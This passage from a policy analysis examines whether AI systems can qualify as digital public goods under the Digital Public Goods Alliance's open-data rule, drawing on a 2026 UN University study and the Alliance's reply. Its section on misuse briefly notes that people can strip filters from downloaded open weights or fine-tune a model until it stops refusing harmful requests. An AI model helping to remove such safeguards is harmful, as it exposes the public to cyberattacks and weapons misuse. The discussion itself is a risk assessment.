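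Verification was still under discussion in November 2026. *Attribution, Commons and Open Source AI* (2026), from the Open Knowledge Foundation (OKFN), announced a session with the Alliance's standards team at its annual meeting in Paris on putting the Open Source AI Definition into practice. The topics included licensing, data privacy, compliance and verification, which OKFN described as practical questions that had lingered since the OSI released the definition.

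### Two language models compared

Developers and their supporters often call a model "fully open" without listing its parts. Public AI, a non-profit service that hosts models from public institutions, described version 1.5 of the Swiss language model Apertus this way in July 2026. An applicant to the Registry would have to back up that label with a licence for each component.

The table below applies the component list to two older models. OLMo is a family of language models that the Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, first released in 2024. Mistral 7B is an open-weight model that the French company Mistral AI released in 2023. The comparison is an illustration, not a decision by the Alliance.

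| Component | OLMo | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Published as the Dolma collection under an open database licence | Not published |
| Validation and test data | Largely public benchmarks, whose licences need separate checks | Public benchmarks for the reported results; no validation data published |
| Training code | Published under an open-source licence | Not published |
| Code for running the model | Published under an open-source licence | Published under an open-source licence |
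| Architecture | Published in the code | Published in the code |
| Weights | Open-source licence | Open-source licence |
| Datasheet | Published with Dolma | None |

Mistral 7B would fail because its training data and code are not public, even though its weights have the same permissive Apache 2.0 licence as OLMo's. It would also have failed under the expert group's more lenient proposal, because the OSI's definition requires the training code and a detailed description of the data. The dispute over open data therefore does not affect a typical open-weight model, but it does affect developers who publish everything they lawfully can, such as a hospital that releases its code, its weights and a full description of the patient records it must keep private.

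OLMo comes much closer to meeting the requirements, but its owner would still have to show relevance to the Sustainable Development Goals and supply the required information on harm. A general-purpose language model can help with almost any goal, which makes a specific connection harder to demonstrate than for a crop-disease tool. The licences of the test sets could also be an obstacle, since the Alliance requires open test data and developers commonly measure their models on benchmarks that other people wrote.

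The greatest uncertainty concerns the texts inside Dolma. The collection contains trillions of words, mostly from web pages but also from scientific papers, program code, social media posts, encyclopedia articles and old books. The Allen Institute released it under the Open Data Commons Attribution Licence, which covers rights in the database as a whole but expressly excludes any rights in the individual items. Newspapers and bloggers whose writing appears in the collection keep their copyright.

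An open licence on a web-crawled data set therefore covers only the compiler's own rights in the selection and arrangement of the texts. Anyone who republishes the texts still needs permission from their owners or an exception in the law of the country concerned. Privacy is a separate issue, since a page that is free of copyright can still contain someone's home address.

The Alliance's rules do not resolve this problem. Owners must comply with applicable law, and the datasheet must name the data's sources. Gimpel and Mirón Torres add that owners must state who owns the data and what rights exist to reuse or distribute it. Neither the 2025 announcement nor the documentation guide explains how reviewers should treat millions of web pages by unknown authors. OLMo's data passes if a licence on the collection is enough, but if every text inside must be openly licensed, it almost certainly fails,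 as does the data behind nearly every other large language model trained on the open web.

The second reading fits the rule's purpose better, because the Alliance wants people to be able to reuse the data, and a licence that covers only the container gives them little assurance about the contents. The first reading is more practical and would allow at least some language models onto the Registry. Applicants cannot plan sensibly without knowing which reading the reviewers will adopt.

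Openly licensed texts still come with conditions. Wikipedia's licence, for example, allows anyone to reuse its articles but requires credit, which language models trained on them seldom give. OKFN cited research in which popular AI tools named no source in over 30% of their answers. OKFN, Creative Commons, Open Future, the OSI and the Alliance planned another session at the Paris meeting on how the Standard's indicators could make attribution normal practice.

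The Alliance also has to consider the harm that data collection does to the owners of open material. In July 2026 it published advice, compiled by people from Wikipedia, Open Food Facts and other open projects, on dealing with companies whose automated programs copy the projects' sites in bulk. The copying raises computing bills for the projects, many of which rely on volunteers. The defences that the Alliance surveyed include limiting the rate of downloads, charging commercial users for access and deliberately corrupting the data. Some of these would make it harder for small developers to obtain the open training data that the Standard requires.

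### Three systems on the Registry

The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPG Registry* listed three AI systems among 243 products in July 2026, or about 1.2%. By November the total had risen to 259. In its news posts from June to November, the Alliance did not announce recognising any AI systems. If none was added after July, the share was still about 1.2%.

The United Nations University report of June 2026 gives two different accounts of how many AI systems had qualified. In the foreword, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, wrote that "not a single AI system has been formally recognized" under the Standard. According to the executive summary, "very few" systems meet it. A later passage suggests why the accounts differ. In late 2025, a small number of applications were under tentative review, held up by questions about the openness of their training data and their evidence on harm.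 The foreword probably describes the situation at that time. By July at the latest, it was out of date and "very few" was correct.

Such a small number is consistent with the prediction that the open-data rule would exclude most systems, but does not prove it, because the category had been open for little more than a year and many developers may never have applied. The number of applications and the reasons for rejection would show how much of the shortage is due to the rule. The delays in late 2025 are the best evidence so far that training data was an obstacle, though evidence on harm also delayed applications.

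The count also understates the use of AI in digital public goods, because software stays in the same category when its makers add an AI feature. In October 2026 the Alliance published a case study of the Community Health Toolkit, which is software for frontline health workers. The toolkit's developers are adopting AI while staying within the Standard. The rule on platform independence applies to closed components that a product cannot work without, so an optional AI feature might pass even if its model would not qualify by itself.

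The Inria Foundation pledged in November to nominate Pl@ntNet, a biodiversity platform that identifies plants from photographs, but the announcement did not specify a category. A system like this avoids some of the difficulties of a language model because the people who take the photographs can license them directly.

The Alliance's first survey of where governments run digital public goods found 244 active deployments in 103 countries, but it covered 18 products, all of them software. It offers no evidence yet that governments are adopting the recognised AI systems, or that listing a system on the Registry makes governments more likely to adopt it.

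## The 2026 UN University assessment and the Alliance's reply

The most detailed criticism of the Alliance's rule on training data comes from a study commissioned by one of its own members, the Asian Development Bank, which lends to governments in Asia and the Pacific. The bank joined the Alliance in 2024 and later asked United Nations University's institute in Macau to find out why so few AI systems meet the DPG Standard. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (UN ODET) was a partner in the study, which came out on 25 June 2026. In the bank's *ADB, UN Partners Release New Research on AI Systems* (2026), a senior official says the bank sees great potential in AI but considers it fundamentally different from software, content and data sets.

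The study is not fully independent of either side. The bank intends to submit its own products to the Registry, so it benefits from a standard those products can meet. Mirón Torres of the Alliance took part in the consultations and sat on the launch panel, and the Alliance published its reply two days before the launch.

### Who took part and what the numbers can show

The researchers began with a literature review and a workshop of 25 people in New York in June 2025. They then interviewed 21 experts from governments, UN bodies, companies, universities and civil society, although their table lists only 20. At least two of the experts worked for the bank. In January and February 2026, 37 people answered an online survey sent by email and LinkedIn.

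Survey respondents rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how important ten attributes were for an AI system that is a digital public good. The table shows five of them. "AI readiness" is an index of how well prepared a country's government is to use AI.

| Attribute | All respondents | Higher AI readiness | Lower AI readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely accessible, without third-party interference | 4.70 | 4.58 | 4.92 |
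| Complies with privacy law and protects user data | 4.62 | 4.50 | 4.85 |
| Benefits the public and helps to achieve the SDGs | 4.59 | 4.54 | 4.69 |
| Open source, at least to a certain extent | 4.38 | 4.46 | 4.23 |
| Free of charge | 4.03 | 3.79 | 4.46 |

Respondents approved of almost everything, so the differences are more informative than the scores. The largest gap between respondents from better-prepared countries and the rest concerns price. The researchers call it significant but publish no test. Their averages are consistent with 24 respondents in the first group and 13 in the second, and a standard calculation then puts the true gap anywhere from almost zero to 1.3 points. With ten attributes to compare, one gap of that size could well be chance. Poorer governments plausibly care more about price, but the survey is weak evidence that they do.

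Respondents from developing countries also rated open source lower than those from developed countries, at 4.18 against 4.67. This difference too could be due to chance, but it doesn't support the idea that poorer countries value openness most. Nordhaug had wanted to know how much they value open training data in particular, but the survey didn't measure this, because none of the ten attributes mentions training data. The phrase "at least to a certain extent" also makes it unclear how much openness respondents want, since someone who wants every file published and someone content with the weights could both answer 5.

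The researchers also found that people who rated open source highly tended to rate public benefit lower. They infer that maximum openness can conflict with safe and beneficial results. That may be true, but a correlation in 37 people's ratings is evidence of their opinions and only weak evidence of how AI systems perform.

The interviews are more useful because the interviewees gave reasons. Nine of the 20 said AI needs its own definition of a digital public good, seven wanted to add AI criteria to the current definition, and four preferred the existing frameworks. Supporters of a separate definition cited AI's unpredictable behaviour and complicated training, while opponents warned of fragmented rules and a loss of focus on whether the technology improves people's lives.

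### The four findings

UN ODET's *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods Report* (2026), the press release for the launch, condenses the results into four findings.

The first finding is that openness in AI has several dimensions. Interviewees disagreed about which parts of a system should be open and when, and about what "openness" means. Some had in mind a public utility, with a government guaranteeing access for everyone, while others meant the freedom to use and change a system without asking permission. The finding is convincing as a description, but it does not show that the Alliance should give up its threshold, because a threshold can be set for something that varies by degree.

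The Alliance already accepts the second finding, that openness does not guarantee public benefit, since most of its nine indicators concern something other than the licence.

According to the third, someone has to oversee a system throughout its life, because its behaviour can change as people retrain it or use it in new settings. The Alliance's annual review covers part of this oversight, but only for the core product.

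The fourth finding is that fair access depends on computing power, local data and skills as well as openness. A Cambodian official told the researchers that AI that doesn't support Khmer would be useless to people who speak only Khmer. The study also cites research showing that most clinical AI data sets come from a few rich settings, mainly the United States and China, so diagnostic tools trained on them may work less well elsewhere.

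### Degrees of openness and gated data

United Nations University makes ten non-binding recommendations, several addressed to donors and governments. One is to use the Model Openness Framework to describe how open each system is, rather than to pass or fail it. Gimpel and Mirón Torres reply that the Alliance already uses the framework, but as a threshold that only the framework's most demanding class meets.

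These positions are easier to reconcile than the exchange suggests. The Alliance could keep its pass mark and also publish a description of each system that does not meet it, because the recommendation does not propose another pass mark.

The proposal on sensitive data would change the standard to let a system qualify with gated access, in which approved users can see the data on stated conditions. For example, a hospital could place its X-rays with a data trust, a body that manages data on behalf of the people concerned, and researchers would apply to the trust for access. The arrangement would have to specify its legal basis, the terms of access, who represents those people, how they share in the benefits, and which institution is accountable for misuse.

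The Alliance rejects this for now. Gimpel and Mirón Torres refuse to lower the Standard's requirements "pre-emptively". They want better tools for governing data first, after which the Standard could change. The Alliance's framework for assessing a product's maturity does not cover gated data.

The Alliance has good reason to be cautious, because an owner could set up an application form and then turn everyone away, and two reviewers who rely largely on the owner's account might not notice. But the Alliance did not state in its reply what would make the tools good enough, so it could postpone the change indefinitely. Hospitals also have less reason to build an expensive access scheme while it earns them no recognition.

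A limited trial would be a reasonable compromise. The Alliance could admit only systems whose owners cannot legally publish the data, and require an outside body to decide on applications and report how many it accepts and refuses. A separate label in the Registry would distinguish these systems from fully open ones.

The Alliance has been reviewing its open-data requirement. In March it planned to carry out the review in the second half of the year (Digital Public Goods Alliance, *From Shared Principles to Practice*, 2026), and its June reply welcomed the study as a contribution to that review. The Alliance's news posts (2026) up to 18 November report no outcome, so the requirement still stands. When Kazakhstan joined the Alliance that month, it committed to working with the Asian Development Bank and United Nations University to test frameworks for AI-enabled digital public goods on its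 own national examples. These trials could supply practical evidence that interviews and ratings cannot.

### Responsibility, computing power and local testing

After a developer releases a system, other people retrain it and build it into services that the developer may never hear about. United Nations University therefore recommends that every AI digital public good come with a published responsibility map stating who is responsible for updates, incidents, complaints, compensation and the origin of the data.

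Gimpel and Mirón Torres regard full mapping as a job for the whole ecosystem, to which the Alliance's members can contribute through licences and purchasing rules. They have a point, because a developer that gives a model away cannot promise to handle complaints at a clinic abroad. But the developer can state who repairs faults, how to report them and how long it will maintain the system, and the Standard could require it to do so.

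The researchers also want evidence that a system suits the place where a public body will use it, including tests in local languages and a way for users to seek redress. They propose adding a short annex with indicators of social value, cost, risk and long-term upkeep. The Alliance answers that its model cards, datasheets and recommended risk assessment already cover these requests. That answer overstates the Alliance's requirements, because the developer need not test the system in the languages of the countries that adopt it or measure whether anyone has benefited. The researchers also recommend tying funding and renewal to regular reports on results, which donors could do without waiting for the Alliance.

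The Standard can do least about unequal access to computing power. The study puts the cost of training a single large language model at $300–400 million. It recommends shared public computing centres based on existing American, European and Japanese schemes, with money from development banks and priority for public-interest projects. These centres are meant to prevent dependence, so contracts should let users move their models and data elsewhere.

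Gimpel and Mirón Torres respond by emphasising small, task-specific models. These cost far less to train, but they do not remove the need for shared computing centres. A government that wants a general assistant in its own language could avoid most of the training cost by starting from an existing model, but it would still need many processors to serve millions of people.

The study also calls for training the officials who buy AI systems, and for national or regional centres that can test the systems for local languages and conditions. Gimpel and Mirón Torres support such centres in principle but note that the Standard does not require adaptation to local conditions. The centres would fill a gap, because the Alliance does not review local installations. However, the study describes local testing capacity as a "prerequisite" for adoption, and under that rule the countries with the fewest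 experts would wait longest. Centres that serve several countries would shorten the delay.

### Misuse of open models

In their foreword to the study, two Asian Development Bank directors warn that requiring full openness may increase the risk of misuse. Several interviewees agreed, and the study gives cyberattacks, weapons development and misinformation as examples.

A company that offers a closed model runs it on its own machines, so the company can refuse requests, watch for suspicious activity and cut off a customer. Someone who has downloaded an open model's weights escapes all of these controls. They can delete any filter the developer placed around the model, or train it further on examples of complying with harmful requests until it stops refusing them. If the developer later discovers a dangerous ability, the developer can correct it only in the next version.

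One interviewee suggested releasing systems in stages: first the research, then online access, and finally the weights once the developer understands the risks. This would give the developer time to find problems. It would also keep the system off the Registry until the last stage, because the Standard requires published weights.

United Nations University reported these concerns from interviews and did not measure how much open models help attackers. People can remove safeguards, but the resulting harm depends on what the model can do and what an attacker could obtain elsewhere. For example, removing the safeguards from a tuberculosis detector would be of little use to a criminal.

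Defenders of openness reply that outsiders can examine an open model without the owner's permission and may find faults that the owner missed or concealed. If the training data is also open, they can check whether the model learned from dangerous material. Restrictions also leave more control with the few companies that own the leading closed models, which some interviewees saw as a danger in itself. These replies are persuasive for small, specialised systems but weaker for a model that could help someone carry out a serious attack, because someone who finds a fault after release cannot withdraw the model.

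The most capable open-weight models would generally fail the Standard because their training data is unpublished, before reviewers had to consider whether the models were dangerous. Many would also fail because of their licences. According to the study, leading releases still use licences written by their developers, such as Meta's for Llama 3.1, which requires very large platforms to get separate permission.

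If the developer of a powerful model published everything, the harm indicator would be the main safeguard. It covers possible misuse but sets no limit on dangerous capabilities and requires no independent test of skills such as hacking. That is adequate for a plant identifier but not for a powerful general-purpose model. The data rule currently excludes most such models by accident, so the Alliance should strengthen the harm indicator before it relaxes that rule.

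### Companies that take open data and give nothing back

Some owners of open data object that AI companies use their work and give nothing back. The demand for open training data could make this worse, because a licence that lets a small team in Nairobi use a data set gives the same right to the largest companies, which have far more computing power to exploit it.

In *The DPG Defence Playbook*, Gimpel and Ayodeji (2026) assess 27 possible responses against the Open Definition, which the Standard uses for data. They classify four as compliant, four as compliant only if the owner also keeps a free route open, 12 as in a grey area and seven as non-compliant. The table gives examples.

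| Measure | Status |
|---|---|
| A machine-readable notice asking automated programs to stay away | Acceptable |
| Paid high-volume access for companies | Acceptable if the same data is also free |
| Tests that check whether a visitor is human | Grey area |
| Refusing access because of the applicant's intended use | Fails |
| Corrupting the data to spoil AI training | Fails |

The measures that fully comply give an owner little power over an unwilling company. Two are notices the company can ignore, one is a set of standards for crediting sources, and the last is public funding for open data as critical infrastructure, which only governments can provide. Paid access is more promising. The Wikimedia Foundation sells companies fast, structured access to Wikipedia's content while keeping the same content free to everyone. This works for a very large collection that companies want to query constantly,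 but a small language archive may have nothing they would pay to receive faster.

The guidance is also unclear about access controls. It quotes the Alliance's rule that owners may use logins, access keys and limits on download speed if these do not discriminate, but its tables put access keys and download limits in the grey area. The rule is clearer for hospitals. A hospital may ask people to register, but it breaks the rule if it refuses applicants because of their intended use, even though it has to refuse some applicants to protect its patients.

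The Nwulite Obodo Open Data Licence does not meet the Open Definition because it does not give everyone the same rights. It requires users in high-income countries to share benefits with the community that supplied the data, so it treats a listed American company differently from a researcher in Nairobi. Many people would call that difference fair.

Gimpel and Ayodeji point out that the Open Definition dates from 2005 and write that the current framework is "simply no longer sufficient" for large-scale use by machines. This is in tension with the reply Gimpel co-wrote a month earlier. If open licences cannot secure a fair return for communities, the case for data trusts is stronger, because a trust can negotiate with companies and set terms that an open licence cannot.

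The Alliance prefers remedies in law, public funding and shared norms. Its *Navigating the Paradox of Open* (2026) says that its aim is "not a retreat from openness". New laws and funding could help every project at once, which no single owner's defences can do, but they will take years, and volunteers have to pay for their servers in the meantime.

Commercial use alone is not a sufficient reason to drop the data rule. AI companies already collect much of the open web whatever its licence, and another copy does not diminish the original, although serving it costs money. The objection to commercial use is much stronger for material that exists nowhere else online, such as recordings of a language with few speakers, because publishing it gives companies data they could not otherwise collect from the web.

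### The DPGs for AI Collection

On 29 October 2026 the Alliance launched the DPGs for AI Collection, a selected list of digital public goods that people can use to build, test or adapt AI. The Alliance describes the first entries as data infrastructure, language data sets, semantic parsers (programs that turn ordinary language into a form computers can process), safety tools and a platform for comparing models. AI models are also eligible, but the Alliance named none among the first entries in its announcement.

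In March the Alliance had given three examples of such resources: Mozilla Common Voice, a collection of speech in many languages; simpleAudit, a framework for AI safety tests; and compar:IA, a French government service for comparing chatbots, which aims to reduce their linguistic and cultural biases.

An entry in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's DPGs for AI Collection must already be a digital public good, be useful at some stage of developing or running AI, and have a documented effect in practice. The selection favours tools for places with few resources and for neglected subjects. New entries can join at any time, according to the Collection's page. The Alliance runs the Collection with the UN International Computing Centre, the Open Data Institute and the research organisation Digital Futures Lab.

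The Collection widens the Alliance's effort from finished AI systems to the materials and tools for making them. It follows the Alliance's 2024 call for digital public goods that make open training data easier to find, prepare and share (Ayodeji, 2025). A safety tool or speech data set can help a hospital whose own model will never qualify as a digital public good because its patient records are private. The Alliance can therefore support useful AI without first settling the dispute over gated data.

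The Collection only partly answers United Nations University's recommendations on local data and testing. It makes existing resources easier to find, and the Open Data Institute has promised a toolkit to help governments judge how ready they are for AI. The Collection does not fund new recordings, processors or staff, but the Alliance invites funders to use it as a list of projects to support.
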